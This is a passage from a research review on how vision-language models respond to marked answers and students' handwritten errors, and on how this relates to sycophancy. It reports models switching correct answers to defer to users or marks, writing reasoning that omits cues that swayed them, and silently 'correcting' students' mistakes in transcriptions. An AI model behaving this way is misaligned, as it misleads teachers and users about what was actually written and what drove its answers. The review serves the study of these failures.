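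The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. They found a similar pattern in photographs without added cues. When birds appeared against an unusual background, models often misclassified them and cited the background. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, classified 96% of birds correctly against a typical background and 64% against an unusual one, and cited the background in 76% of the cases examined. In photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women, models classified hair colour a little less accurately for blond men and for women who weren't blond, but almost never cited gender as an influence. If this explanation is right, models should acknowledge a printed answer key more readily than a stray highlight, because relying on a key seems more reasonable.

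A model that acknowledges misleading cues more often doesn't necessarily make fewer errors. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a misleading text hint to misleading marks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on the polygon scenes rose from 44 to 49 out of 50, while the errors in which it mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to 6. In the 49 wrong answers, the model's reasoning mentioned only the hint in 35, only the marks in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. Counting any mention as acknowledgment would therefore hide how rarely the model mentioned the marks.

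Instructing models to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not reliably help either. Errors increased in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in two and decreased in three. On the recoloured photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, since the hint can affect the answer through the steps the model does write down. They also point out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its final answer, even if the hint played no part in its reasoning. Explanations can leave out other influences too. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) removed single objects from photographs and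 found that explanations sometimes failed to mention an object whose removal had considerably changed the model's prediction.

Examining a model's internal state can partly address this problem. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal state just before it answered, copied it into a new prompt without the image, and measured the probability of the endorsed wrong option. In 13 cases where the model had switched without mentioning the marks, this probability averaged 46.5%, compared with 20.7% when the state came from the clean copy. In the four cases where it did mention them, the figures were 73.5% and 9.0%. This shows that the marks changed which answer the model was about to give, even when its reasoning didn't mention them. It doesn't show whether the model represented the marks as a reason for that answer.

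### Which explanations the tests separate

These tests are good evidence for expression, the last of the hypothesis's four links, in at least some models. They are much less useful for choosing between the worksheet hypothesis and competing explanations.

These tests are most informative about the attention account, on which models drift towards whatever stands out. Thicker boxes shifted answers in some of the models Balasubramanian and colleagues tested, and larger type shifted GPT-4o-mini's answers, though neither clearly identifies an answer as correct. Attention therefore probably contributes to mark-following. Attention alone less easily explains the responses of InternVL3.5-8B, which mentioned the marks in 27 of the 31 polygon scenes where it followed them. If its written reasoning is reliable, the model treated the marks as relevant to the answer, but it may only have been describing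 something conspicuous.

These results weaken the information account, which treats a mark as evidence, but don't rule it out. Models followed marks on questions they had already solved, so they weren't doing so simply because they didn't know the answer, though they may still have been unsure of it. Lim and Lee recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each letter, so their data could be reanalyzed to check whether the model followed marks less when it had been more confident on the clean copy.

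None of the tests compared the same model before and after preference training, so they don't test the agreement account. They also didn't include any wrong but unmarked answers or solutions, which are needed to test the expectation account.

The information account and the worksheet hypothesis also overlap. A model can use a mark as evidence only if it has learned roughly how reliable marks are, and completed worksheets are one place it could have learned this.

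### Contrasts still missing

Three comparisons would distinguish between the explanations better than another test of a single mark, especially if researchers also tell the model that the marks are random. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Student's circle or printed key | Teacher's tick or cross | Before or after preference training | Marks described as random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
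| Learned from worksheets | Key has more influence | Tick attracts, cross repels | Present before | Following persists |
| Information | Key has more influence | Tick attracts, cross repels | Present before | Following stops |
| Attention | Equal if equally noticeable | Both attract | Present before | Following persists |
| Agreement | Circle has more influence if the user drew it | Tick attracts, cross repels | Mostly appears after | Following weakens |
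| Expectation | Both have influence | No clear prediction | Present before | No clear prediction |

To compare a student's circle with a printed key, researchers would put marks of similar size and contrast on the same wrong option. One page would have a pupil's name and pencil marks, and the other would have printed type and the heading "Answer key". A control page should have the heading but no mark, because the heading alone might affect the answers. Models respond to the stated source of a judgment in text. Li and colleagues tested eight models designed to choose from fixed options and appended wrong judgments to questions the models had answered correctly. The models switched to a wrong answer on 13.35% of these questions when the judgment came from an earlier system, 17.16% when it came from a user and 29.14% when it came from a tool. We don't know whether they distinguish pencil from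 print in the same way.

A cross can mean that an answer is wrong, but people also use crosses to select an option on forms and ballots. Researchers could make the meaning clear without explaining it in the prompt by showing a graded page on which a teacher has ticked several correct answers and crossed one, then asking about the crossed question. They could also test an equally large red symbol with no conventional meaning, to estimate how much a mark affects the model's answer just by drawing attention to an option.

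These comparisons don't need very large samples. Suppose a model responds differently to a tick and a cross on a fifth of the questions, and follows the tick 10 percentage points more often overall. Researchers would need about 155 questions the model can solve to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each question in all 40 combinations of option order, letters and marks would take 6,200 images for each kind of mark.

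Comparing a model before and after preference training is harder to arrange, because it requires a developer's intermediate models. A model's ordinary and reasoning versions cannot be used instead, since both have usually gone through post-training. A pretrained model may also ignore instructions, so researchers should measure the probability it gives to each letter after "Answer:" and test the later version the same way.

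Some evidence suggests that later training can greatly change how much a model defers to written judgments. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with three models that other developers had built from it to choose among fixed options. Wrong written judgments turned 47.10% of the original model's correct answers into errors, compared with 15.16%, 19.25% and 33.36% for the three derived models. If later training can have this much effect, we cannot determine what a finished model learned from worksheets only by testing how it responds to marks.

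## How models read students' wrong answers

In the tests with marked options, an experimenter picks a wrong answer and draws attention to it. In ordinary schoolwork, the pupil makes the mistake and nobody plants a cue. A teacher who photographs the page wants to know what the pupil did. A model can get this wrong without being influenced by a mark, by describing what a correct solution would show instead of what is on the page.

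### Correct and incorrect work on the same problem

The largest test of this kind uses a dataset from *DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025), built from 2,030 images supplied by ASSISTments, an online learning platform. Each image has a maths problem on the left and one student's handwritten response on the right. In one problem, students had to draw x < 5/2 on a number line. Teachers described all the responses and wrote 11,661 questions and answers about them, and language models generated another 44,362 from the descriptions.

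Lucy and colleagues later tested 11 VLMs released in 2025 on these questions. About four fifths of the questions were about content, such as how many triangles the student drew, and a model doesn't need to judge the mathematics to answer them. The models' lower accuracy on work with errors came mostly from the content questions.

Perhaps students make more errors on problems that are also hard for models to read. To check this, the researchers compared responses to the same problem, using the regression

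yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁sᵢⱼ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is a model's average score on content questions about response i to problem j, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The term uⱼ accounts for how easy or hard problem j is for the model, and εᵢⱼ is the residual. β₁ is therefore how much higher the model scores on correct responses than on incorrect ones to the same problem. It ranged from 0.059 for GPT-5 to 0.101 for Llama 4 Scout, or about 6 to 10 percentage points.

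Students who struggle might also submit messier pages, so the lead author redrew 336 responses with a digital pen, half of them correct and half incorrect, keeping everything in its original position. Accuracy generally rose on the clean versions, but the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect work remained in all four models. It shrank from 10.0 to 5.8 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 9.2 to 7.3 in Llama 4 Scout and from 5.5 to 4.3 in GPT-5, and grew slightly in Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 8.9 to 9.6. Untidiness may explain part of the gap in some models, but not most of it.

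### Nine squares where the student drew twelve

One question in the dataset is how many squares a student drew to represent cups of red paint. The student drew 12, which was wrong. Students who solved the problem correctly drew 9, and the model answered 9.

Lucy and colleagues looked for this pattern in every content question that several students' responses shared. When a model answered incorrectly about work with an error, they checked whether its answer was true of most students with correct work. This was the case for 29% to 35% of these wrong answers, the range mentioned earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 highest.

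A model's mistake can also match correct work by chance. A model that miscounts 12 squares might happen to say 9, and the researchers did not estimate how often this would happen. Some questions also make the error more likely. One was about the number of dots in a student's array, but the student hadn't drawn an array. The correct solution had 12 dots, so a model that describes a 12-dot array may be accepting the question's premise as well as assuming a correct solution. About two thirds of the mistakes did not match correct work, so they need another explanation.

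The researchers suggest that the cause is training mostly on correct mathematics, but they did not examine any training data to test this. Their explanation is also broader than the worksheet hypothesis, because a model could learn the same expectation from a textbook or typed proof that contains no filled-in answers.

Some models usually overlooked errors when asked about them, as expected if they had learned that completed work is correct. Others reported errors in correct work, which such learning would not explain. Even versions from the same developer differed in which of these mistakes they made. On yes-or-no questions about whether a student had done something correctly, some models were barely better than chance.

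### Solving the problem without finding the mistake

Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) introduced *FERMAT*, a benchmark of 2,244 handwritten solutions to school maths problems, in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* It gives researchers more control because they know exactly what is wrong with each page. The team had GPT-4o introduce typical errors into correct solutions, such as an arithmetic slip or a misused formula, and checked the results by hand. Then 43 people copied the solutions onto paper and photographed them. In 340 of the solutions the change was harmless, such as a renamed variable, so a model couldn't score well by always reporting an error.

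The nine models, all from 2024, had to detect, locate and correct errors. They were poor at detection, with balanced accuracy ranging from 50% to 65% when they worked directly from the image. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faulty and sound solutions, and guessing scores 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro located the error in only 43% of cases but wrote an acceptable corrected solution in 76%. A model can do this by solving the problem afresh, without identifying where the student went wrong.

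Nath and colleagues also had the models do the three tasks in sequence, attempting a correction only after detecting and locating an error. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell to 50%. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to models being too cautious in the first step, where they judged many faulty solutions correct. Models located errors more accurately in typed text, so handwriting was part of the difficulty, but showing them images of the same solutions in print helped only a little on average.

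These scores are too old to show what current models can do, but they show that a model can be good at solving problems and weak at detecting errors. A model that solves a problem well also makes a definite prediction about what the page should contain.

### How a wrong digit becomes a right one

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, tested whether such an idea changes what a model reads. They used recorded pen strokes to assemble false equations, each one digit away from a true one, and asked models to transcribe them. Given 85 × 5 = 415, eight of ten open models wrote 425, the correct product, which the researchers call a repair.

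Some repairs happen by chance. A model that often confuses 1 with 2 will occasionally read 415 as 425 without doing any arithmetic. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama replaced the operator with a handwritten triangle, which makes the equation meaningless, and recorded how often each model misread each digit as another. They used these rates to calculate how many repairs to expect by chance. On 300 new equations, each read three times, the ten models made 431 repairs, compared with an expected 42. Nine models met the researchers' criterion of strong evidence for at least twice as many repairs as expected.

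Even so, repairs made up at most 8% of any model's readings in this test. Stronger commercial models made them too. GPT-6 Luna made 31 where 4 were expected, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 where 1.6 were expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 where 2.9 were expected, which is too few to be conclusive.

Illegible handwriting can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers kept the same image of the final digit and changed only the numbers being added, subtracted or multiplied, so that a different final digit would make the equation true. When the models transcribed the whole equation, they wrote that other digit 2 to 29 percentage points more often than when the written digit was correct. When asked only for the digit in that position, they wrote it at most 4.4 points more often. So the models could usually read the digit but often replaced it while writing out the equation.

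When the models copied the same false equations from typed text, they made repairs at most 0.7% of the time, so the repairs aren't just a habit of correcting arithmetic wherever it appears. They seem to require both an image and a strong expectation about what it contains.

The effect also appeared on photographs. In 232 *FERMAT* solutions with one wrong whole number, the ten models wrote the correct number in its place in 7% to 32% of readings. They wrote a different wrong number, as far from the written one as the correct number was, only three times in nearly 7,000 readings, so ordinary misreading can't plausibly account for the corrections.

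People who build grading systems have also found that models sometimes correct students' mistakes when transcribing them. In an example from *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student wrote 3 + 2 = 6, and GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected it in one of three transcriptions. Telling the model not to correct errors solved the problem in this example, but not in every case. The transcription prompt in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* likewise tells the model to preserve students' mistakes exactly.

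Models do something similar with ordinary words. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the inner letters of some words in printed documents, so a page might contain "prbolem". Two traditional text-recognition programs never restored the normal spelling. Among VLMs, the share of errors on scrambled words that were restored spellings ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash to 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in transcription. This tendency doesn't depend on worksheets, and a VLM can avoid it, at least on clean print, as Gemini 3 Flash did.

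### When the model knows the expected answer

Students also correct themselves, so a page may show several answers to a question when only one counts. In the exams used for *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, students wrote one capital letter for each answer in a printed table. Some crossed out a letter and squeezed another into the same cell or wrote it above the table. An older detection program read 90.9% of the 3,141 answers correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read 97.6% correctly. Crossed-out answers were among the main cases that Gemini read correctly and the older program did not, though the study gives no separate accuracy for them.

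A VLM can therefore often tell a rejected answer from an intended one. A model that treated every visible answer as equally valid would have trouble with these cells.

The study also varied whether the prompt listed the correct letters alongside the student's answers. The table shows how this affected grading.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted, without list | With list | Right answers rejected, without list | With list |
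|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 11 | 52 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4 | 32 | 137 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 80 | 144 | 27 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1 | 193 | 239 | 39 |

The list made models more likely to read an answer as the correct letter, whether or not the student had written it. This helped students whose correct answers were hard to read, but it also led Grok-4.3 to accept about a quarter of the roughly 750 wrong answers. The handwriting was the same in both conditions, so the change must have come from the list.

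This is the most direct evidence that expectation can alter how models read real students' answers. It probably overstates the effect in everyday use, where the prompt seldom contains the answers. But graders often supply a reference solution, and *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reports that models sometimes added text that resembled the reference solution but was missing from the student's work, which inflated the score.

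### Animals with an extra leg

If expectation is a general problem, it should also affect pictures unrelated to school. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Five leading models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy across seven kinds of image was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. On questions about animals' legs, accuracy was 2%.

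The models' image encoders had captured the extra legs. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output could determine the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the background, which makes the subject less recognisable, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of 16 models on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. People answered 98.9% of questions correctly on normal images and 97.5% on altered ones. The models' average fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and in 77% of their errors on altered images they gave the familiar number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones. It could have scored well on normal images by knowing how many ears a rabbit has rather than by counting them.

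When the researchers removed a part, models wrongly gave the familiar number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added parts. A student's solution often has a step or a label missing, and a model may be more likely to fill in such a gap than to overlook something extra.

Warning the models that counts might be unrealistic raised their accuracy on altered images by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that replacing the subject's name with a more general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the models must have been recognising the subject from the picture.

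Models can form expectations from patterns within an image as well as from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers were the number that the pattern implied. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models can't have memorised them. Similarly, nine right answers on a worksheet might lead a model to expect the tenth to be right, even if it had never seen a worksheet in training.

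### One assumption can cause opposite errors

The idea that models treat completed work as correct and the idea that their expectations override what they see seem to predict opposite mistakes. Under the first, a model shown 85 × 5 = 415 should conclude that the product is 415. Under the second, it should calculate 425 and report that the student wrote 425. The mistakes in DrawEduMath and DiploMat are of the second kind, because the model describes the student's work as closer to the correct solution than it is.

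But an assumption that students are usually right can produce either mistake. Suppose 415 and 425 are the only possibilities, and the model assumes that a student's answer is correct with probability a. From the ink alone, it gives a probability v that the student wrote 415. From its own calculation, it gives a probability s that 425 is correct. If the two numbers are equally likely before the model looks at the page or calculates, the possible combinations have these weights:

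- The student wrote 415, and 415 is correct: av(1 − s)
- The student wrote 425, and 425 is correct: a(1 − v)s
- The student wrote 415, and 425 is correct: (1 − a)vs
- The student wrote 425, and 415 is correct: (1 − a)(1 − v)(1 − s)

Dividing each weight by their sum gives its probability. The table shows the results for a = 0.95.

| Ink shows 415 (v) | Calculation gives 425 (s) | Probability that the student wrote 425 | Probability that 415 is correct |
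|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The model misreads the page when the writing is untidy and the sum is easy, but accepts the wrong answer when the writing is clear and the sum is harder. It probably makes neither mistake when the writing is clear and the sum is easy. This could explain why models follow crisp, computer-drawn marks on multiple-choice questions but misdescribe students' handwriting. Both behaviours might come from an assumption that marked answers are correct, which a model could have learned from completed worksheets, among other places.

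Other results fit this account poorly. A model that weighed the evidence this way would rarely repair a digit it could read clearly, but about half of the 431 repairs in DiploMat involved digits that the model had read correctly every time it was shown them without the operator and equals sign. Models also don't consistently treat students' answers as correct. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked whether a student's equation was correct, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 94% of true equations and 54% of false ones, which suggests a bias towards acceptance. But InternVL3.5-38B answered yes for only 14% of true equations and 1% of false ones, so such a bias can hardly explain why it still repaired false equations far more often than chance would predict.

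The better explanation for most of these errors is therefore that models report what they expect to see instead of what the image shows. This explains errors with misspelt words and five-legged pumas as well as schoolwork, and researchers have changed models' readings by changing what the models expect. Completed worksheets in training data may still strengthen the effect on school pages. None of these studies tested that, because none compared how models read the same wrong answer on a worksheet and somewhere else.

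### The same sum on two kinds of page

Researchers could make that comparison by placing the same handwritten sums on blank paper and on a completed worksheet with a student's name, a title and nine other answers. The sums should include some that the model reliably gets right and some that it doesn't. In separate prompts, researchers would ask the model to copy the student's number and to give the correct result. They would count how often the model writes the correct result when asked to copy the student's number, and how often it gives the student's number as the correct result.

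| Comparison | "Completed means correct", learned from worksheets | Expectation overriding sight |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheet or blank paper | Both errors more common on the worksheet | No difference |
| Hard or easy sums | Model accepts the student's number more often on hard sums | Model miscopies less often on hard sums, because it expects no particular result |
| Other answers on the worksheet all right or half wrong | Little difference if the habit is fixed | No difference, unless the other answers shape what it expects |

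The wording of the copying question can change a model's answer. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama erased the results from their equations and asked what number the student had written as the answer. Five of the ten models still gave a number more than half the time, perhaps because they took the question as a request to do the sum. On the original, unerased images, Gemma-4-12B replaced the student's number with the calculated result in 8% of its answers to this question. It stopped doing so when the researchers asked for an exact copy of the number even if it was wrong. The test should use the stricter wording and include some sheets with the answer erased.

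The test would also need a fairly large sample, because good models rarely miscopy wrong answers. If a model miscopies 5% of wrong answers on blank paper and 10% on worksheets, researchers would need about 435 sums on each kind of page to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clear difference would show that the model treats worksheets differently from blank paper. To find out whether it learned this from worksheets in its training data, researchers would have to repeat the test on models trained with and without those pages.

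## Whether following marks goes with other kinds of deference

A pupil can sway a VLM by circling B on a worksheet or by typing "I think it's B". In both cases the model defers, meaning that it follows a signal of someone else's judgement. But a model that follows circles may not defer to users. If it does both, the two behaviours may have different causes inside the model, and training that reduces one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. No published study appears to have tested the same models with both marked images and the standard sycophancy tests, so the evidence is indirect.

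### What the word "sycophancy" covers

Lim and Lee first called their effect "visual sycophancy" and later renamed it "agreeableness bias". Other researchers still group it with sycophancy. The literature review in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, for example, discusses it alongside tests in which a user openly disagrees with the model.

The name matters because it suggests a cause and a remedy. A developer who thinks of mark-following as sycophancy will probably look for the cause in preference training and teach the model to stand up to users. That may not help if the model treats the circle around an answer as part of the question. "Agreeableness" is similarly misleading because it implies that the model is agreeing with somebody.

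Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, use "visual sycophancy" for a different failure. They asked nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each about an all-black image, without user pressure. In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black image made statements such as "the image is blank" more probable and changed the model's other predictions, yet the model still answered as if it could see something. Pixtral-12B did this on 71.8% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B on 0.9%. Earlier versions of the paper reported 75.9% overall because Hong and Quan had mistakenly counted many refusals as answers.

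These models had no mark or opinion to defer to. Hong and Quan suggest that "visual akrasia", meaning acting against one's own better evidence, would describe the failure equally well. The models' failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often they would follow a circle.

### Whether the same models do both

A student's mention of an answer is the closest textual counterpart to a pupil's circle, and *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested its effect on five language models using MMLU questions. Accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by as much when the student mentioned a wrong one. Most of the effect came from models changing their answers to match the student's. Lim and Lee also used MMLU, so researchers could easily give one model the same questions with either a student's remark or a circle.

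*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-SY, the first benchmark of sycophancy in VLMs, built from 1,500 simple questions about photographs. After the model answered correctly, the user asked it to switch to a particular wrong answer, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. GPT-4V switched in about 31% of cases when the tone was suggestive or polite and 57% when it was forceful. LLaVA-1.5 switched most often, in 94.6% of cases on average.

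Yet LLaVA-1.5 barely responded to marks in Lim and Lee's experiment. A model can therefore defer to users without following marks, though LLaVA-1.5 may have barely responded because it often misperceives marks. A fair comparison needs a model that can reliably identify the marked option.

The choice of sycophancy test also matters. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, tried to separate sycophancy from "authority bias", or excessive trust in whoever wrote the question. Their benchmark, AIpsych, has 40,000 questions about 2,000 photographs. It first asks the model to choose among flawed descriptions of an object, such as one with the wrong colour. If the model picks one, the next prompt repeats the question and asks whether it contains a mistake. A third prompt adds the instruction "Don't be sycophantic". The model's two answers about the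 mistake determine how its behaviour is labelled.

| Does the question contain a mistake? | Answer when told not to be sycophantic | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Authority bias |
| No | Yes | Type I sycophancy, a strong sign |
| Yes | Yes | Type II sycophancy, a weak sign |
| Yes | No | Logical inconsistency |

Larger models generally showed less authority bias and more sycophancy. Authority bias fell from 93.1% in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 16.4% in the 72-billion-parameter version, while the two types of sycophancy together rose from 0.2% to 58.4%.

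The answers don't fully justify these labels. A model that twice finds no mistake may trust the question's author, or it may not have seen the object's colour properly. A model that notices the mistake but still picks an option may be following the instruction to choose. When Liu and colleagues gave three of the images to 120 students, 31% of the responses also fell into the Type II category. The distinction is still useful for worksheets, because trust in the author is a reason to follow a printed answer key, while a wish to please is a reason to follow an answer the user circled.

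GPT-4o-mini's results differ widely between tests. AIpsych classes 86% of the model's behaviour as one of the two types of sycophancy, the highest total of any model tested. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, it reversed its judgement in only 3.1% of cases on one dataset and 4.2% on another, among the lowest rates. Lim and Lee found that it followed marks moderately often. Mark-following could therefore appear to go with sycophancy or against it, depending on the test.

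There is better evidence that models that give way to one kind of verbal pressure tend to give way to others. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, where they applied seven kinds of pressure to models that had first answered questions about medical images correctly. Appeals to authority grouped with corrections from a supposed expert, and emotional appeals grouped with claims of consensus. Guo and colleagues infer that a common tendency to comply lies behind all seven, but they did not test marks.

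### Why switching rates can mislead

A correlation between switching rates can also have a simpler explanation, which is that some models hold all their answers less firmly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated firmness from influence. For a model's own answer a and a suggested answer x, they defined

gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

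push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

In the worksheet example, the model gives D a probability of 0.85 and B 0.05, so the gap is log 17, or about 2.8. A circle around B with a reliability of 0.80 should give a push of log 12, or about 2.5, which is too small to change the answer. If the model had given D only 0.55 and B 0.15, the gap would be about 1.3 and the same push would change the answer.

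A model with small gaps will therefore often switch answers in response to marks, users and experts, even if it processes each differently. To learn whether these behaviours are related, researchers should compare the pushes, or at least compare questions with similar gaps.

The timing of a suggestion matters too. When Yao and colleagues put "I think the answer is X" before the question, with X a wrong option, the post-trained models changed their answers on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the same sentence came after the model's answer, they changed their answers on 61% to 100%. A mark is usually on the page before the model answers, so mark-following rates can't be compared directly with those from MM-SY.

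Not all VLMs that reason before answering show this pattern. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on clock faces, pathology images, mathematics problems and questions about social stereotypes. When the wrong claim came after the model's first answer instead of alongside the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average switching rate rose from 40% to 51%, but Grok 4.2's fell from 37% to 11%.

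A flat statement of the wrong answer was the most effective of their five kinds of pressure. When it came with the question, it changed 57.9% of correct answers on average, compared with 45.1% for a claim of authority and 39.8% for an appeal to consensus. Expressing strong conviction had the least effect on four of the five models. A circle resembles the flat statement, since it gives an answer but no reason, speaker or degree of confidence. The flat statement's effect makes it less surprising that marks can be so influential without any social pressure, and suggests that models sometimes treat such statements as information about the question rather than as a user's opinion.

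### Whether the behaviours share a cause inside the model

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in how LLaVA-1.5 divides its attention between the image and the text. They trained versions of the model to resist wrong opinions, and in the upper half of the network these versions attended more to the image.

The researchers then increased this attention without training. Before the network normalised its attention scores, they replaced each score e for a part of the image with e + λ|e|, where λ sets the strength of the change. In the upper layers, this reduced the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 gave way from 94.6% to 64.4% and raised the accuracy of its first answers from 84.7% to 88.3%. The same change in the lower layers cut accuracy to 26.8%. Two other models improved less. In InstructBLIP, the rate fell from 68.8% to 59.6%, but accuracy also fell by about 8 points.

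The same intervention could make mark-following worse. Paying more attention to the image weakens the influence of a typed opinion, which is outside the image, but could strengthen the influence of a circle, which is part of it. If neglect of the image is an important cause of sycophancy, the two behaviours may have partly opposite causes. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving marked questions to the modified models.

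Another way to look for a common cause is to find an internal pattern associated with sycophancy and test whether it also affects mark-following. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found such patterns in three language models. Using questions in which a user had stated an opinion, the researchers took each model's average internal state when the answer agreed with the user and subtracted its average when the answer disagreed. Adding three standard deviations of this difference to the model's internal state raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 on 20 new prompts, and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. OLMo 3's score barely changed.

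Researchers could use typed opinions to find the same pattern in a VLM, then subtract it while the model answers marked questions. If the marks then influenced its answers less, the two behaviours would probably share some internal processing. The test should also subtract a random pattern of the same size as a control, because any large change to a model's internal state can alter its answers.

Following marks and other kinds of deference may also both work through the model's written reasoning. In Islam and colleagues' experiments, a model's reasoning and answer usually gave way to pressure together. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, the researchers took questions on which a model had given way to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with its own earlier, correct reasoning, but kept the image and the user's claim. This restored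 the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on mathematics problems and 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

The mathematics result is similar to what Rahimiakbar and colleagues found with marks when they started Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies with the model's original answers. But text already in a reply could outweigh almost any misleading cue, so the similarity is weak evidence that marks and opinions affect the model in the same way.

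### Where models learn to defer

If models learn to defer to users and to marks at different stages of training, the two behaviours are less likely to have a common cause. Researchers have disagreed about when models learn to defer to users. Yao and colleagues trace the dispute to 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger pretrained PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

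Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known evidence for the opposing view, that preference training causes deference. They found that people and preference models, which predict people's ratings, often rated well-written sycophantic replies above correct ones.

The mathematics of preference training shows how both sides could be partly right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the standard objective, in which training chooses the probabilities π(y | x) of replies y to a prompt x so as to maximise

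E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here r is the reward, π_base is the model before preference training, and the KL term penalises moving away from it. A larger β allows the model to move further. The best solution is proportional to π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)), so training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply against a correcting one by

exp(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)).

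If the earlier model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time and β times the difference in reward is 1, training raises the rate to about 23%. If the two replies earn the same reward, the rate stays at 10%. Preference training can therefore strengthen a tendency the model learned earlier.

Yang and colleagues measured how much this happens in three language models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of responses they counted as sycophantic.

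| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
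| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models' tendency to protect the user's self-image grew mostly during fine-tuning on example replies. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreeing with opinions came from a final round of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after preference training.

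Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. When Yang and colleagues scored the training data using the internal pattern they had found, the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning. However, other AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had probably been through preference training themselves, so human ratings could have influenced the data indirectly.

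Yao and colleagues' results help explain the disagreement. They tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that the pretrained versions already deferred to claims in the prompt, moving further towards an answer from a professor than towards one from a stranger who was usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons in each family on each of four datasets, and 196 of the 200 went in the same direction before and after post-training.

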